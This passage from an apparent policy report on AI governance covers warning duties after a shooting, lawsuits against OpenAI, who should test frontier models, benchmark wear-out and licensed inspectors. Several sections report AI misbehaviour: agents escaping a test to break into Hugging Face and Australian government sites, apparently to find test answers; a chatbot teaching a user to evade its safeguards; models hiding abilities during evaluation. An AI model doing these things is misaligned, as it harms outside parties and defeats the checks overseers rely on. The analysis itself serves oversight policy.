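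By late February, OpenAI had changed its policy and said the new version would have sent the messages to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). OpenAI also promised the Canadian government a direct contact for the police and better detection of banned users who return. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

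British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, alleging that the company failed to warn the police and never delivered promised reforms (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). Days later, a journalist reported that ChatGPT had taught the Tumbler Ridge shooter how to get around its safeguards. Canada's federal government said this raised "serious questions" (Vennavally-Rao, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*, 2026).

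In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a famous precedent on warnings, California's supreme court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. A chatbot company, by contrast, has millions of users and no professional relationship with most of them, and it may not know whom a violent user intends to hurt. But this company's employees had read the user's conversations and judged them serious enough to ban her.

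### Should the law require companies to tell the police?

The law already requires companies to report some kinds of misuse. American companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material they learn of to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit clearinghouse, though federal law does not require them to search for it. Anthropic sent the center 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to tell the authorities if they learn of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The Act covers some features of Claude, though it was not written with chatbots in mind.

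Child abuse images are relatively easy to report accurately. In 12,614 of its reports, Anthropic had matched a file against known images. A conversation about a shooting is much harder to judge, because the user might be planning a murder, writing a novel or trying to get help with frightening thoughts.

A numerical example shows how large this problem could be. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning a killing. An automated filter catches 90 of them and wrongly flags only one in 1,000 of the other users, which is about 100,000 innocent people. If the company reported everyone the filter flagged, the police would receive more than 1,100 reports for every real plan the filter caught. If trained reviewers removed 99% of the false alarms and kept all the real cases, about one report in twelve would be correct.

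Even reports about obvious crimes can overwhelm the police. Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found in 2024 that American officers struggled to tell which reports of online child abuse were urgent, partly because companies sent so many with too little information. A company that can be fined for missing a threat but not for raising a false alarm will report nearly everything.

People also tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend. If they expect the police to read these conversations, some who might have asked for help will say nothing, or will use an open model on their own computer, where no company can see them. Mandatory reporting would also give governments much of the surveillance that Huemer wanted, without their having to build it. American courts could treat a company that must search its customers' conversations as a government agent, and exclude evidence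 it finds without a warrant.

The danger is much greater in countries that persecute their critics. The Malian consultant was helping an intelligence service watch the population, and Anthropic found officials in Iran and China using Claude to profile dissidents. A rule requiring developers to report "threats" to the local police in every country would give such governments some of the information they were looking for.

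These are strong objections to making companies scan every conversation and report whatever looks suspicious. They are weaker against a narrow duty to report credible threats to life that a company's reviewers have already read, even if no attack is imminent. Such a duty would probably have covered Tumbler Ridge. Without one, each company decides when to call the police, and may change its policy only after people have died. The duty should apply only where independent courts control what the police do with the information, and companies should have to publish how many reports they make. It would also require a publicly funded specialist police unit to receive the reports.

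### When the state sues the developer

British Columbia's suit is one of several that governments have brought. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* reports that eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

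In many of these allegations, the chatbot's user is the victim, so punishing harmful users would not help. The suits rely largely on what OpenAI told its customers, which supports Thierer's point that states already have general laws they can apply to AI. But the suits began after people had allegedly been harmed, and if the cases settle, the courts may never decide what precautions a developer must take to protect its users.

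California brought a different kind of case on November 16, when it sued OpenAI over alleged safety failures. In July, during an OpenAI test of how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, AI agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to the complaint described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Hugging Face's investigators think the agents were looking for the answers to the test.

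California has sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading the public about its safety and creating a public nuisance (a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people). The state wants the court to order the company to change its practices. OpenAI objected that the suit singles it out for a problem that all the major AI labs have found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

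The state also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, which would hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size. The court might count violations differently and reach a much larger sum, but a court order would probably matter more than the fine.

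Even a state with legal power to demand documents may struggle to learn what happened. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI had made 27 incidents public when California sued it. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state alleges the company answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted documents, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. If the allegation is true, California can learn about the danger it is trying to police only from the company it is suing.

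### Who is responsible for the Medicare breach?

California's complaint also mentions the Australian government websites that OpenAI's agents entered in June 2026. Australia has found it harder to say who broke the law at Medicare. Under its Criminal Code, a person who causes unauthorised access to restricted data commits an offence only if they intend the access and know it is unauthorised. OpenAI's staff had assigned the agent to collect public data, so by the company's account nobody intended the unauthorised access. A court cannot convict the agent because the law does not treat software as a person.

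Australia could try to show that OpenAI was negligent, but a civil claim usually needs a measurable loss. The agent saw non-public statistics, which is hard to put a price on. If an agent did the same thing and also found a way to alter payments, it could cause enormous losses, but the company would be no more careless. The size of the damage is therefore a poor guide to how strict the law should be about precautions.

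California might obtain an order that makes OpenAI's testing safer for Australians too. But California's attorney general is accountable to Californians, and OpenAI would pay any penalty in California, not Australia. A country that relies on another government's lawsuit also depends on the developer being based somewhere with a prosecutor who actively pursues such cases.

The "failure to prevent" offence that Australia is considering would remove the need to prove that somebody intended the breach. Australia has used this approach against foreign bribery since 2024. If an employee or other associate bribes a foreign official for a company's benefit, the company is guilty unless it can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent the bribery. A similar law for AI could hold a developer responsible for an agent's break-in unless the developer had taken adequate precautions. The burden of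 proof would fall on the developer because it chose the agent's task, built its safeguards and kept the records of what it did.

The law would also have to require developers to report misuse, since Australian police had no reason to look for the Medicare breach until OpenAI disclosed it. After a report, a court would still have to decide whether the developer's precautions were adequate, which it could do only if someone competent had tested them.

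## Who should test advanced AI models?

The developer is well placed to test its own precautions because it knows the model best, has the computers to run it and can start months before release. But it loses money if the model fails the tests, and it often decides what counts as failing.

Testing consists of four jobs, which need not go to the same people. Suppose a government fears that a new model could break into hospital computers. The first job is to design a test, perhaps by building ten imitation hospital networks with realistic flaws. The second is to run the test by giving the model tools and time and recording what it does. The third is to judge the result. If the model breaks into three networks, it might be seriously dangerous, or those three might just have been unrealistically weak. The fourth is to act on that judgment by releasing the model, improving its safeguards or keeping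 it off the market.

| Job | What it mainly requires | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing the test | Knowledge of the danger and of AI models | The test measures the wrong thing |
| Running the test | Access to the model, equipment and skilled staff | The tester gives up early and misses what an attacker would find |
| Judging the result | Independence from the developer | A worrying result passes as acceptable |
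| Acting on it | Legal authority, if the developer is unwilling | Nothing happens |

A developer is well equipped to run the test but badly placed to judge the result. A legislature can forbid a release, but hardly any legislator could build an imitation hospital network for a test. Splitting up these jobs has drawbacks, though. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out that people who interpret a score may need to know in detail how the test was built. Developing some methods also takes repeated trials on the particular model, so the people who invent them need about as much access as the people who run them.

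### Who should invent the test?

Thurnherr and colleagues describe four ways to develop an evaluation:

- A government institute does it alone. It is independent of the companies and can use classified information, but the work is expensive and does little to help outside testers develop.
- A government institute does it with experts under contract. This brings in specialised knowledge and still allows access to secrets, at the price of more coordination.
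- Outside groups do it with grants from governments, foundations or AI companies. They can try experimental ideas and repeat one another's work, but officials have less control over quality.
- An AI company does it. The company has the skill and the model, and the work costs less, but it gains from a test that its own products pass.

The paper refers to nine criteria for choosing among these approaches but lists only eight, four about the danger and four about the method. The criteria are meant to identify who could develop a particular test, and then which of them should develop it.

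The table applies all eight to two tests. The first is whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon from published information. Thurnherr and colleagues discuss this example and suggest an uplift study, which measures how much a model helps people with a task. The second, which they do not discuss, is an ordinary reliability check of whether a travel agency's chatbot gives customers correct advice about cancelling a booking.

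| Criterion | Biological weapons knowledge | Chatbot reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise in the danger | Scarce | Common; the agency's staff know the right answers |
| Need for secret information | Low, since the information is public | Low |
| Urgency | High if harm could come soon and no good test exists | Low; complaints expose failures quickly |
| Incentive to prevent the harm | Weak, since strangers bear most of it | Fairly strong, since the agency loses customers |
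| Access to the model | Ordinary, unless the developer will publish the weights | Ordinary |
| Cost of development | Fairly low | Low |
| Technical skill | Modest | Modest |
| Ease of checking that the test works | Moderate | High; anyone can compare the answers with the booking rules |

For the biological test, Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that governments fund several outside groups, and perhaps also require AI companies to develop tests that others can verify. Few people know how to design such tests, and a model might help in many ways, so it makes sense for several groups to look for them. Thurnherr and colleagues' cost estimate seems optimistic if the study puts volunteers in a real laboratory. The agency can write or buy its own reliability test, and under the criteria the state has little reason to take part.

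A small change to the biological question would change who should do the testing. If testers must examine a model's inner workings to be sure whether it can give detailed instructions for an advanced weapon, they may need classified information as well as deep access to the model. In that case, Thurnherr and colleagues would have government develop the test in-house. A government that gave one body all biological testing would therefore assign some of it to the wrong place.

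The criteria have no weights, so officials can still disagree when the criteria conflict. For example, the developer may be able to produce an urgently needed test fastest but also have the most to gain from a lenient one. Thurnherr and colleagues would then ask whether and how soon a public body could detect a bad test. If an outside expert could expose a bad test in a week, letting the developer write the test is a reasonable risk. If nobody could tell the test was bad until people were hurt, it is worth waiting for someone more independent to write it.

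### How do other dangerous industries divide the work?

In the Oxford-led study *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues examined who carries out inspections in nine areas. Eight were American: aviation, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, radio devices, and the computer security of nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth was the European Union's supervision of large online platforms. For each area, they asked who develops the inspection, who collects the evidence and who judges it, but not what happens afterwards.

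Their advice for AI has three steps. The first is to ask how critical an inspection is, which depends on the harm to outsiders, how uncertain the risk is, how hard a company's claims are to verify, and how sensitive the information is. A critical inspection needs an independent inspector. The second is to ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them up efficiently. If there are thousands of inspections and none involves dangerous secrets, private firms will usually be more efficient. The third is to choose an inspector who meets those needs.

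Aviation and radio equipment are at opposite ends of the range of government involvement in safety testing. American officials help to develop the safety inspections for aircraft, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private bodies collect and judge the evidence, and officials check those bodies, because there are far too many devices for officials to examine and a faulty one does comparatively little harm.

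The team scored each industry from 1 to 3 on factors such as risk and secrecy, and averaged the scores. It also scaled each regulator's staff to the size of the American AI industry, which it put at $25 billion in 2024.

| Industry | Average score | Public inspection staff | Staff scaled to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear computer security | 2.66 | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 2.43 | 1,800 | 600–900 |
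| Medical devices | 2.29 | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Power-grid computer security | 1.86 | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | 1.43 | Under 30 | Under 30 |

Advanced AI scored from 1.7 to 2.86, so it might need less public inspection than the power grid or more than a nuclear plant. Stein and colleagues concluded that if the risk proves high, a country like the United States will need hundreds of public inspectors. Most would have to be technical specialists, as most inspectors are in aviation and medicine.

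Scaling by revenue is crude, as the authors acknowledge. If AI companies doubled their prices, they would not need twice as many inspectors. Counting the tests gives a better estimate. Suppose six developers each release four important models a year, and inspectors test each model for five dangers. That makes 120 tests a year. Stein and colleagues thought testing for a single danger could take up to a dozen people. If each test took a dozen people one month, the work would need 120 full-time inspectors, and if each took three months, it would need 360. These hypothetical totals are also in the hundreds, but they depend heavily on how often companies release models and how long they will wait for each test.

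The study recommends that public bodies run the tests that involve both grave danger and deep access to the model. A black-box test uses only a model's inputs and outputs, as a customer would. A white-box test examines the model's internal workings, and a grey-box test falls in between. An inspector with deep access learns valuable trade secrets and may discover how to make the model help with an attack. Governments already have security clearances and secure buildings for such information, and they do not depend on the developer for contracts. Since only a few companies make frontier models, officials might be able to keep up. Under the proposal, they could work alongside appointed experts and senior staff from the developer.

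Stein and colleagues would leave most other inspections to private firms under public supervision. These include checks of a company's risk management, many checks of its computer security, and standard black-box tests. Other industries already have experienced inspectors of risk management and computer security, and competition might improve black-box testing.

The study describes how regulators divide the work, but it does not measure whether this division reduces accidents. It assumes that inspections work better when the inspector's strengths suit the risk. That is plausible, but a regulator may also have its present duties because of an old scandal or political bargain. The study's histories suggest that the right division changes over time. In aviation and medicine, officials learned enough from doing inspections themselves to write standard guidelines, and could then hand more of the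 work to private inspectors. A government that leaves AI testing to others from the start may never learn enough to supervise them.

### Who should choose and pay the inspector?

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to hire auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Factories could choose their auditors, so one that expected a bad report could look for someone more lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that tested the effect of removing that choice. It is the strongest experimental evidence on how to pay inspectors.

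The sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers chose 233 at random for a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, or about $900. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average, which was usually too little to cover honest measurement.
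- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but engineers who measured the same plants found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of their readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

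The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest firms. Average pollution at the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary. The dirtiest plants improved most.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much the source of the auditors' pay mattered by itself. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses had their own effect, but the researchers did not randomise them separately. The regulator was convinced enough to require random assignment in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

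AI testing has the same conflict of interest, since a tester who wants another contract has a reason to please the developer. If frontier developers are allowed to pick the external auditors that the White House has told them to hire, the arrangement resembles Gujarat's old system more than its new one.

Other parts of the Gujarat experiment are harder to copy. Two engineers who measure the same chimney can expect similar results, but what a tester finds in an AI model depends on the tester's skill and persistence. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, while few organisations can test a frontier model for the most serious dangers. AI testers may also need the developer's permission to get access to the model. METR, a non-profit evaluator, did some of its early work under confidentiality agreements that, according to its chief executive, gave it no formal authority to raise the alarm.

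Gujarat's regulator could also impose serious penalties. In the year before the experiment, it cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants that filed audits. Duflo and colleagues expected plants to clean up only if an honest report would cost them more than reducing pollution. Better reports on AI models would change little if developers could ignore them without penalty. The researchers warn that their results may not hold in other industries.

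Still, the experiment is a good reason not to let developers choose their own testers. Developers could continue to pay for the testing if a government charged each of them a fee, put the money in a common fund and let an agency assign the testers. Stein and colleagues recommend a mix of public money and industry fees, and Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public bodies negotiate access on the testers' behalf. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that regulators build their own private collection of tests to check companies' results, which would serve the same purpose as the engineers' return visits in Gujarat.

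### Why do good tests wear out?

A published test is a common-pool resource rather than an ordinary public good. Economists use the term for resources, such as fisheries, that are hard to keep people out of and can be exhausted by use. Anyone can use a published test without paying, but when one developer trains a model on the questions, the test becomes less useful to everybody.

SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in August 2024, each based on a real bug in open-source software. A model writes a fix, and automated tests check whether it works. The AI industry quickly adopted the scores as a standard measure of progress. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting them and advised other developers to do the same.

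The coding problems in SWE-bench Verified and their solutions were on the public internet, where companies collect training data, so models could be trained on them without anyone intending to cheat. OpenAI examined one model each from itself, Anthropic and Google, and found that all three could reproduce an original repair or details of the problem's wording for at least some tasks (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

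OpenAI also audited 138 of the 500 problems, which one of its models had often failed, and found that 59.4% of them (about 82) were flawed, mostly because the checks rejected correct repairs or demanded features nobody had asked for. A model that had never seen the answers could therefore hardly score much above 84%. The best score had already reached 80.9%, and a score well above 84% might be evidence that the answers had leaked.

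OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The best score on the test's public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken and withdrew its recommendation, as its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains. The testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

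The same could happen to a safety test. If a developer trains a model on the published questions about weapons, the model may refuse those questions but still answer slightly different ones. Its score would then improve even though the danger remained.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe the problem with a simple equation. A model's score is

s = q + ξ + ε/B

where q is its true quality, ξ is a consistent bias, such as inflation from leaked questions, and ε is random error. B is the validity of the test, meaning how well its questions distinguish between the best current models. A question adds most to B if it is close to the limit of what those models can do and nobody has trained on it.

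Suppose a new test has 200 such questions, each adding one unit to B. Two years later, 160 of them are so easy for models that they add nothing, and leaks have halved the value of the other 40. B has fallen from 200 to 20, so the random error in a score is ten times as large. A regulator that treats the score as being as informative as before will make worse decisions without noticing.

Replacing worn-out test questions costs more as models improve, because fewer people can write questions that are hard for the models. Esposito and Zhang argue that private test makers will spend too little on replacements, since they capture only a fraction of the benefit. If a maker captures a fifth of the benefit, it will stop spending when another dollar produces five dollars of benefit to society. Under Samuelson's rule, spending should continue until another dollar produces only one dollar of benefit.

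One proposal is to keep the live test questions secret and publish nearly everything else: how the testing organisation writes questions, what qualifications the writers have, how it looks for leaks, and how close the test is to no longer being useful. Public or quasi-public money would pay for new questions, and the organisation would be governed independently of the AI companies. A permanent publicly funded testing institute could work this way without being a government department.

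The case for paying collectively is sound, but the evidence for it is weaker. Esposito and Zhang use pay records for more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a company that supplies experts to train and evaluate AI. People doing the hardest quarter of tasks earned a pay premium about 28 percentage points higher than those doing the easiest quarter. This suggests the necessary expertise is scarce, but it does not measure how far private spending falls short, and micro1 benefits if people believe its experts are hard to replace. AI may also reduce the cost of maintaining tests. OpenAI used AI agents to help find the faults in SWE-Bench Pro, though it still needed engineers to review the results.

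Independence is a better reason for such an institute. Whoever controls a test decides which abilities count and when to retire the test. OpenAI's criticisms of SWE-bench Verified were detailed and applied to its own scores, but OpenAI was also a competitor declaring that a shared benchmark no longer worked. An outside body could make that decision without having a competing model of its own.

A secret test could leak if the institute runs its questions on a developer's servers, because the developer may be able to record them. The law would have to forbid training on the questions, or the institute would need a copy of the model on its own computers. Outsiders also cannot easily check a secret test for the kinds of faults OpenAI found. The institute could publish old questions once it had replaced them, and let independent experts inspect the current ones under confidentiality rules. One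 institute should not do everything. Thurnherr and colleagues worry that a government laboratory could become a single point of failure if its budget is cut, and want several testers with different sources of funding.

### Do tests put the burden of proof on the public?

Some people who fear that AI could cause human extinction think evaluations do more harm than good. They argue that companies should have to prove their models are safe, but a company can normally release a model unless a tester finds something alarming, which leaves the public to prove danger. In their view, such testing makes a dangerous project look respectable and takes money and talent away from campaigns for binding laws.

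Failing to find a danger is weak evidence of safety. Suppose testers try 3,000 times to make a model help with an attack and never succeed. If the attempts are independent, the testers can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about one in a thousand (3 ÷ 3,000, by a standard statistical rule). Criminals who made a million similar attempts might still succeed up to 1,000 times. They might also use methods the testers never thought of. Thurnherr and colleagues note that developers can also train or prompt models to hide particular abilities during a test. Britain's AISI says it does not aim to declare any system safe.

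But the law decides who bears the burden of proof, and the same test can be used whether developers must show that a model is safe or regulators must show that it is dangerous. Since 1962 American drug companies have had to show in trials that a medicine is effective as well as safe before they sell it. A regulator with the power to approve releases, as under the proposed MONITOR Act, could require convincing test results from the developer and refuse permission if they were poor. Such a law would be harder to pass if nobody had yet worked out how to do the tests. If no test could provide enough assurance, the regulator could withhold approval, which is what the critics want.

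Testing without consequences is harder to defend. When the policy writer Anton Leicht wrote *The AI Eval Political Economy*, no country required a model to pass an evaluation before release. He warned that alarming results followed by normal releases would teach people to ignore evaluations. If a model then did no obvious damage, opponents of regulation could say that the testers had raised a false alarm. He wanted evaluators to give a clear recommendation each time and to say whether they were worried about the present model or future ones.

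Leicht also sees a conflict of interest, because many evaluation organisations share funders with the policy groups that campaign for compulsory evaluations. The campaigners can therefore seem to be creating business for organisations they are connected to. His example is Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety leader who was involved both in drafting SB-1047, a Californian AI safety bill, and in Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. Leicht says the conflict was eventually resolved but thinks it reduced political support for the bill.

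A rule that benefits testers may still be necessary, just as investors may need audits even though accountants gain from laws that require them. But the testers' interest is a good reason to look for other evidence that the rule is necessary, and to keep testers from writing it. Leicht proposes that evaluation companies act as ordinary businesses without a political mission, and that government institutes and civil society groups commission their work. His remedy depends on someone other than developers hiring the testers, because commercial testers paid by developers would face the same temptation as Gujarat's auditors.

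AI testers also have an incentive to exaggerate danger, which Gujarat's auditors did not. Frightening results attract journalists, and Leicht thinks they can also benefit developers, because a dangerous model sounds powerful. A system that pays for accuracy should therefore penalise exaggeration as well as leniency.

Even when testers are honest, people can disagree about what a result means. If a model deceives people after a tester has prompted it to misbehave, worried readers may see evidence of danger where sceptics blame the prompt. A legislature or regulator should therefore decide before the test which results would block a release. It could rule, for example, that no developer may release a model that breaks into more than two of ten imitation hospital networks under stated conditions. The tester would then only have to report what happened. But developers would aim for exactly two,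 much as Gujarat's auditors reported so many plants just under the limit, so the regulator should repeat some of the tests itself on networks that no developer has seen.

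## Can private inspectors licensed by government do the work?

A regulator can repeat only some of the tests on an AI model. Someone else has to do the rest, and most people who understand frontier models work in the industry. In 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments license private inspectors and make developers hire them. They called this a regulatory market.

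Suppose a legislature wants to stop AI agents from breaking into strangers' computers. A regulatory market would work in four steps:

1. The government sets the outcome. For example, a developer's agents may cause no more than one break-in for every ten million tasks.
2. Private bodies apply for licences. One might plan to attack each model in imitation networks before release, and another to monitor agents as they work. Each has to convince the government that its method will achieve the outcome.
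3. Every developer chooses a licensed inspector, pays it and meets its requirements.
4. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of an inspector whose clients keep missing the target.

The government doesn't have to know the best way to make an agent safe. If monitoring meets the safety target for $3 million and testing before release costs $8 million, developers will switch to an inspector that uses monitoring. If a law required the tests, developers would have to keep paying $8 million until the legislature amended it.

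### What can only government do?

Hadfield and Freedman argue in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that private bodies can supply the technical knowledge governments lack, but that four functions have to stay with the state. Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for licensed inspectors.

One function is to give the rules public legitimacy. How much danger to accept in return for better AI is a question of values, and a private body that answers it speaks only for its members. American railways agreed among themselves on time zones and track gauges, but they were solving a coordination problem, where having a common standard mattered more than which one they chose. People disagree much more about how much risk AI companies may impose on them.

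However, licensing does not ensure that the public makes this choice. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would hold developers and inspectors to a standard of adequately mitigating catastrophic risk, according to Fathom (2026). Unless officials define "adequate", private inspectors will make that value judgement.

Hadfield and Freedman also think that only government can set a minimum standard that binds everyone. A company that controls something everybody needs can come close to doing so. Visa and Mastercard, for example, make shops follow security rules for card data, and a shop that refuses may lose the ability to take cards. The few companies that sell advanced chips could impose safety rules on AI developers in the same way. But they would have to turn away their best customers to enforce the rules, and the public could not vote them out if the rules were bad.

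The claim about liability is stronger. Two companies can agree in a contract which of them pays if a product fails, but they cannot take away the rights of a stranger it injures. Hadfield and Freedman add that insurers cannot price AI risk without clear liability rules. This slightly overstates the problem, since insurers can charge more or limit their cover when the law is unsettled. But uncertainty can make insurance unobtainable. According to Ball, this happened to some American makers of vaccines and aircraft in the 1980s.

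Private bodies also perform the last function, granting and withdrawing licences. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that oversees American brokers, can bar someone from the trade. But it has this power only because federal law requires most brokerage firms to join it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, can also overturn its decisions. Hadfield and Freedman are right that final authority has to rest with a public body.

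If the state lends a private body the power to compel compliance, that body can enforce minimum standards and withdraw licences much as an agency would. Legitimacy is harder to delegate, because an inspector has no special right to decide how much risk strangers should bear. The legislature should make that decision before it licenses any inspectors.

### Ball's voluntary version

Ball's 2025 proposal, published while he was a fellow at Fathom, would let developers choose whether to take part. A developer that joins must satisfy a private body authorised by government that it meets a heightened standard of care. In return, it gets a safe harbour from tort liability (the duty to compensate people one has wrongfully injured) for harm that customers cause by misusing its models.

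Ball compares AI to the telephone network and the electricity supply. A power company may be liable if its badly maintained lines start a fire, but not if a customer uses electricity to commit a crime. He also imagines a world in which people have the minds of apes until somebody finds a spring whose water gives them human intelligence, and starts selling the water. If the seller were liable for everything people then did with their intelligence, nobody could afford to stay in the business.

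He also has practical objections to lawsuits. Victims receive only about half of the money awarded in American tort cases, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. Lawyers also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Manus, an AI agent sold by a Chinese start-up, used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business had injured somebody with it, Anthropic would have been the easiest target, whether or not it was to blame.

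The comparison with telephones is limited because an AI model may write a swindler's words, while a phone company only carries them. Ball himself points out that many of the industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in America, so the protection has usually come with considerable oversight.

Ball's safe harbour would not cover accidents that involved no misuse by a customer. He thought few people would dispute that OpenAI should face liability if one of its models escaped from a test and began defrauding strangers. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. Joining Ball's scheme would not have protected the company from a claim over that break-in.

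Developers would join a voluntary scheme if the lawsuits they avoided would cost more than the inspections and extra precautions. If joining costs $20 million a year, a developer that expects $50 million a year in misuse claims would join, but one that expects $5 million would not. Riskier developers therefore have more reason to join, but only if victims sue and the developer has money to lose. A careless start-up with a powerful model and few assets would probably stay out, though a compulsory system would cover it.

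Victims also lose claims against the developer. In the earlier example of a gang that commits 10,000 frauds of $500 each, a $100,000 safeguard would stop 8,000 of them. If the safe harbour persuades the developer to install it, 8,000 people keep their money, and the other 2,000 lose a claim that most of them would never have brought. Someone left disabled by an attack that a criminal planned with a certified model fares much worse, losing a claim worth perhaps millions when the criminal is unlikely to be able to pay. A legislature could compensate such victims by requiring developers that join to pay into a fund, like the one for vaccine injuries.

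The scheme also depends on developers being liable for misuse. If Congress stopped states from penalising developers for other people's crimes, as the White House has asked, Ball's safe harbour would offer developers little. A House Democrat's draft bill would increase the safe harbour's value by making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

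### What have legislators done with the idea?

California came close to adopting a version of Ball's bargain. The 2025 text of SB 813 would have let the attorney general authorise private bodies to certify AI models. If somebody sued over injury or damage from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise (a "rebuttable presumption"). Legislators later removed the presumption, as the successive versions of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

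Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker law on September 9, 2026. It requires a state agency to designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations", but no developer has to hire one. An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A court might well have considered the audit anyway, so the law adds little reward for hiring an auditor. The law also omits the first step of a regulatory market, because it sets criteria for inspectors but no limit on the harm that models may cause.

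Starting in 2029, a companion law, AB 1405, will require auditors to register before carrying out any AI audit required for compliance with state law. Newsom then ordered the agency to publish its criteria for designating inspectors by May 2027 and asked for advice on stationing inspectors inside frontier companies, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

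Illinois did roughly the reverse of California, which will decide who is fit to inspect but won't require anyone to hire an inspector. Illinois's new law requires frontier developers to get an independent audit every year, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. A regulatory market needs both government approval of inspectors and a requirement that developers hire them.

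Ohio's House Bill 628 keeps the presumption that California dropped. According to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission, the attorney general would license inspectors and could revoke their licences, but participation would be voluntary for both inspectors and developers. The bill had hearings in March 2026. News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* reports that in November the chairman of the committee handling the bill said none of the committee's AI bills was ready for a vote, and that legislators had only until mid-December to pass them.

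The federal proposal is closest to Hadfield and Clark's design. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a House draft from June 2026, would have CAISI license the inspectors who carry out compulsory audits of large developers. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains that developers would not have to follow the inspectors' recommendations. A developer could leave a dangerous flaw in place after an inspector reported it, unless the flaw also broke one of the Act's other rules.

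The draft lost most Democrats' support because it limits state AI laws. On July 23 its sponsors introduced the audit provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Congress has not passed it. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses early, rather than only when a catastrophe is imminent.

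The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the source of California's bill, and Fathom testified for Ohio's. The similarity of these bills is therefore weak evidence that many people reached the same conclusion independently.

### The White House accord

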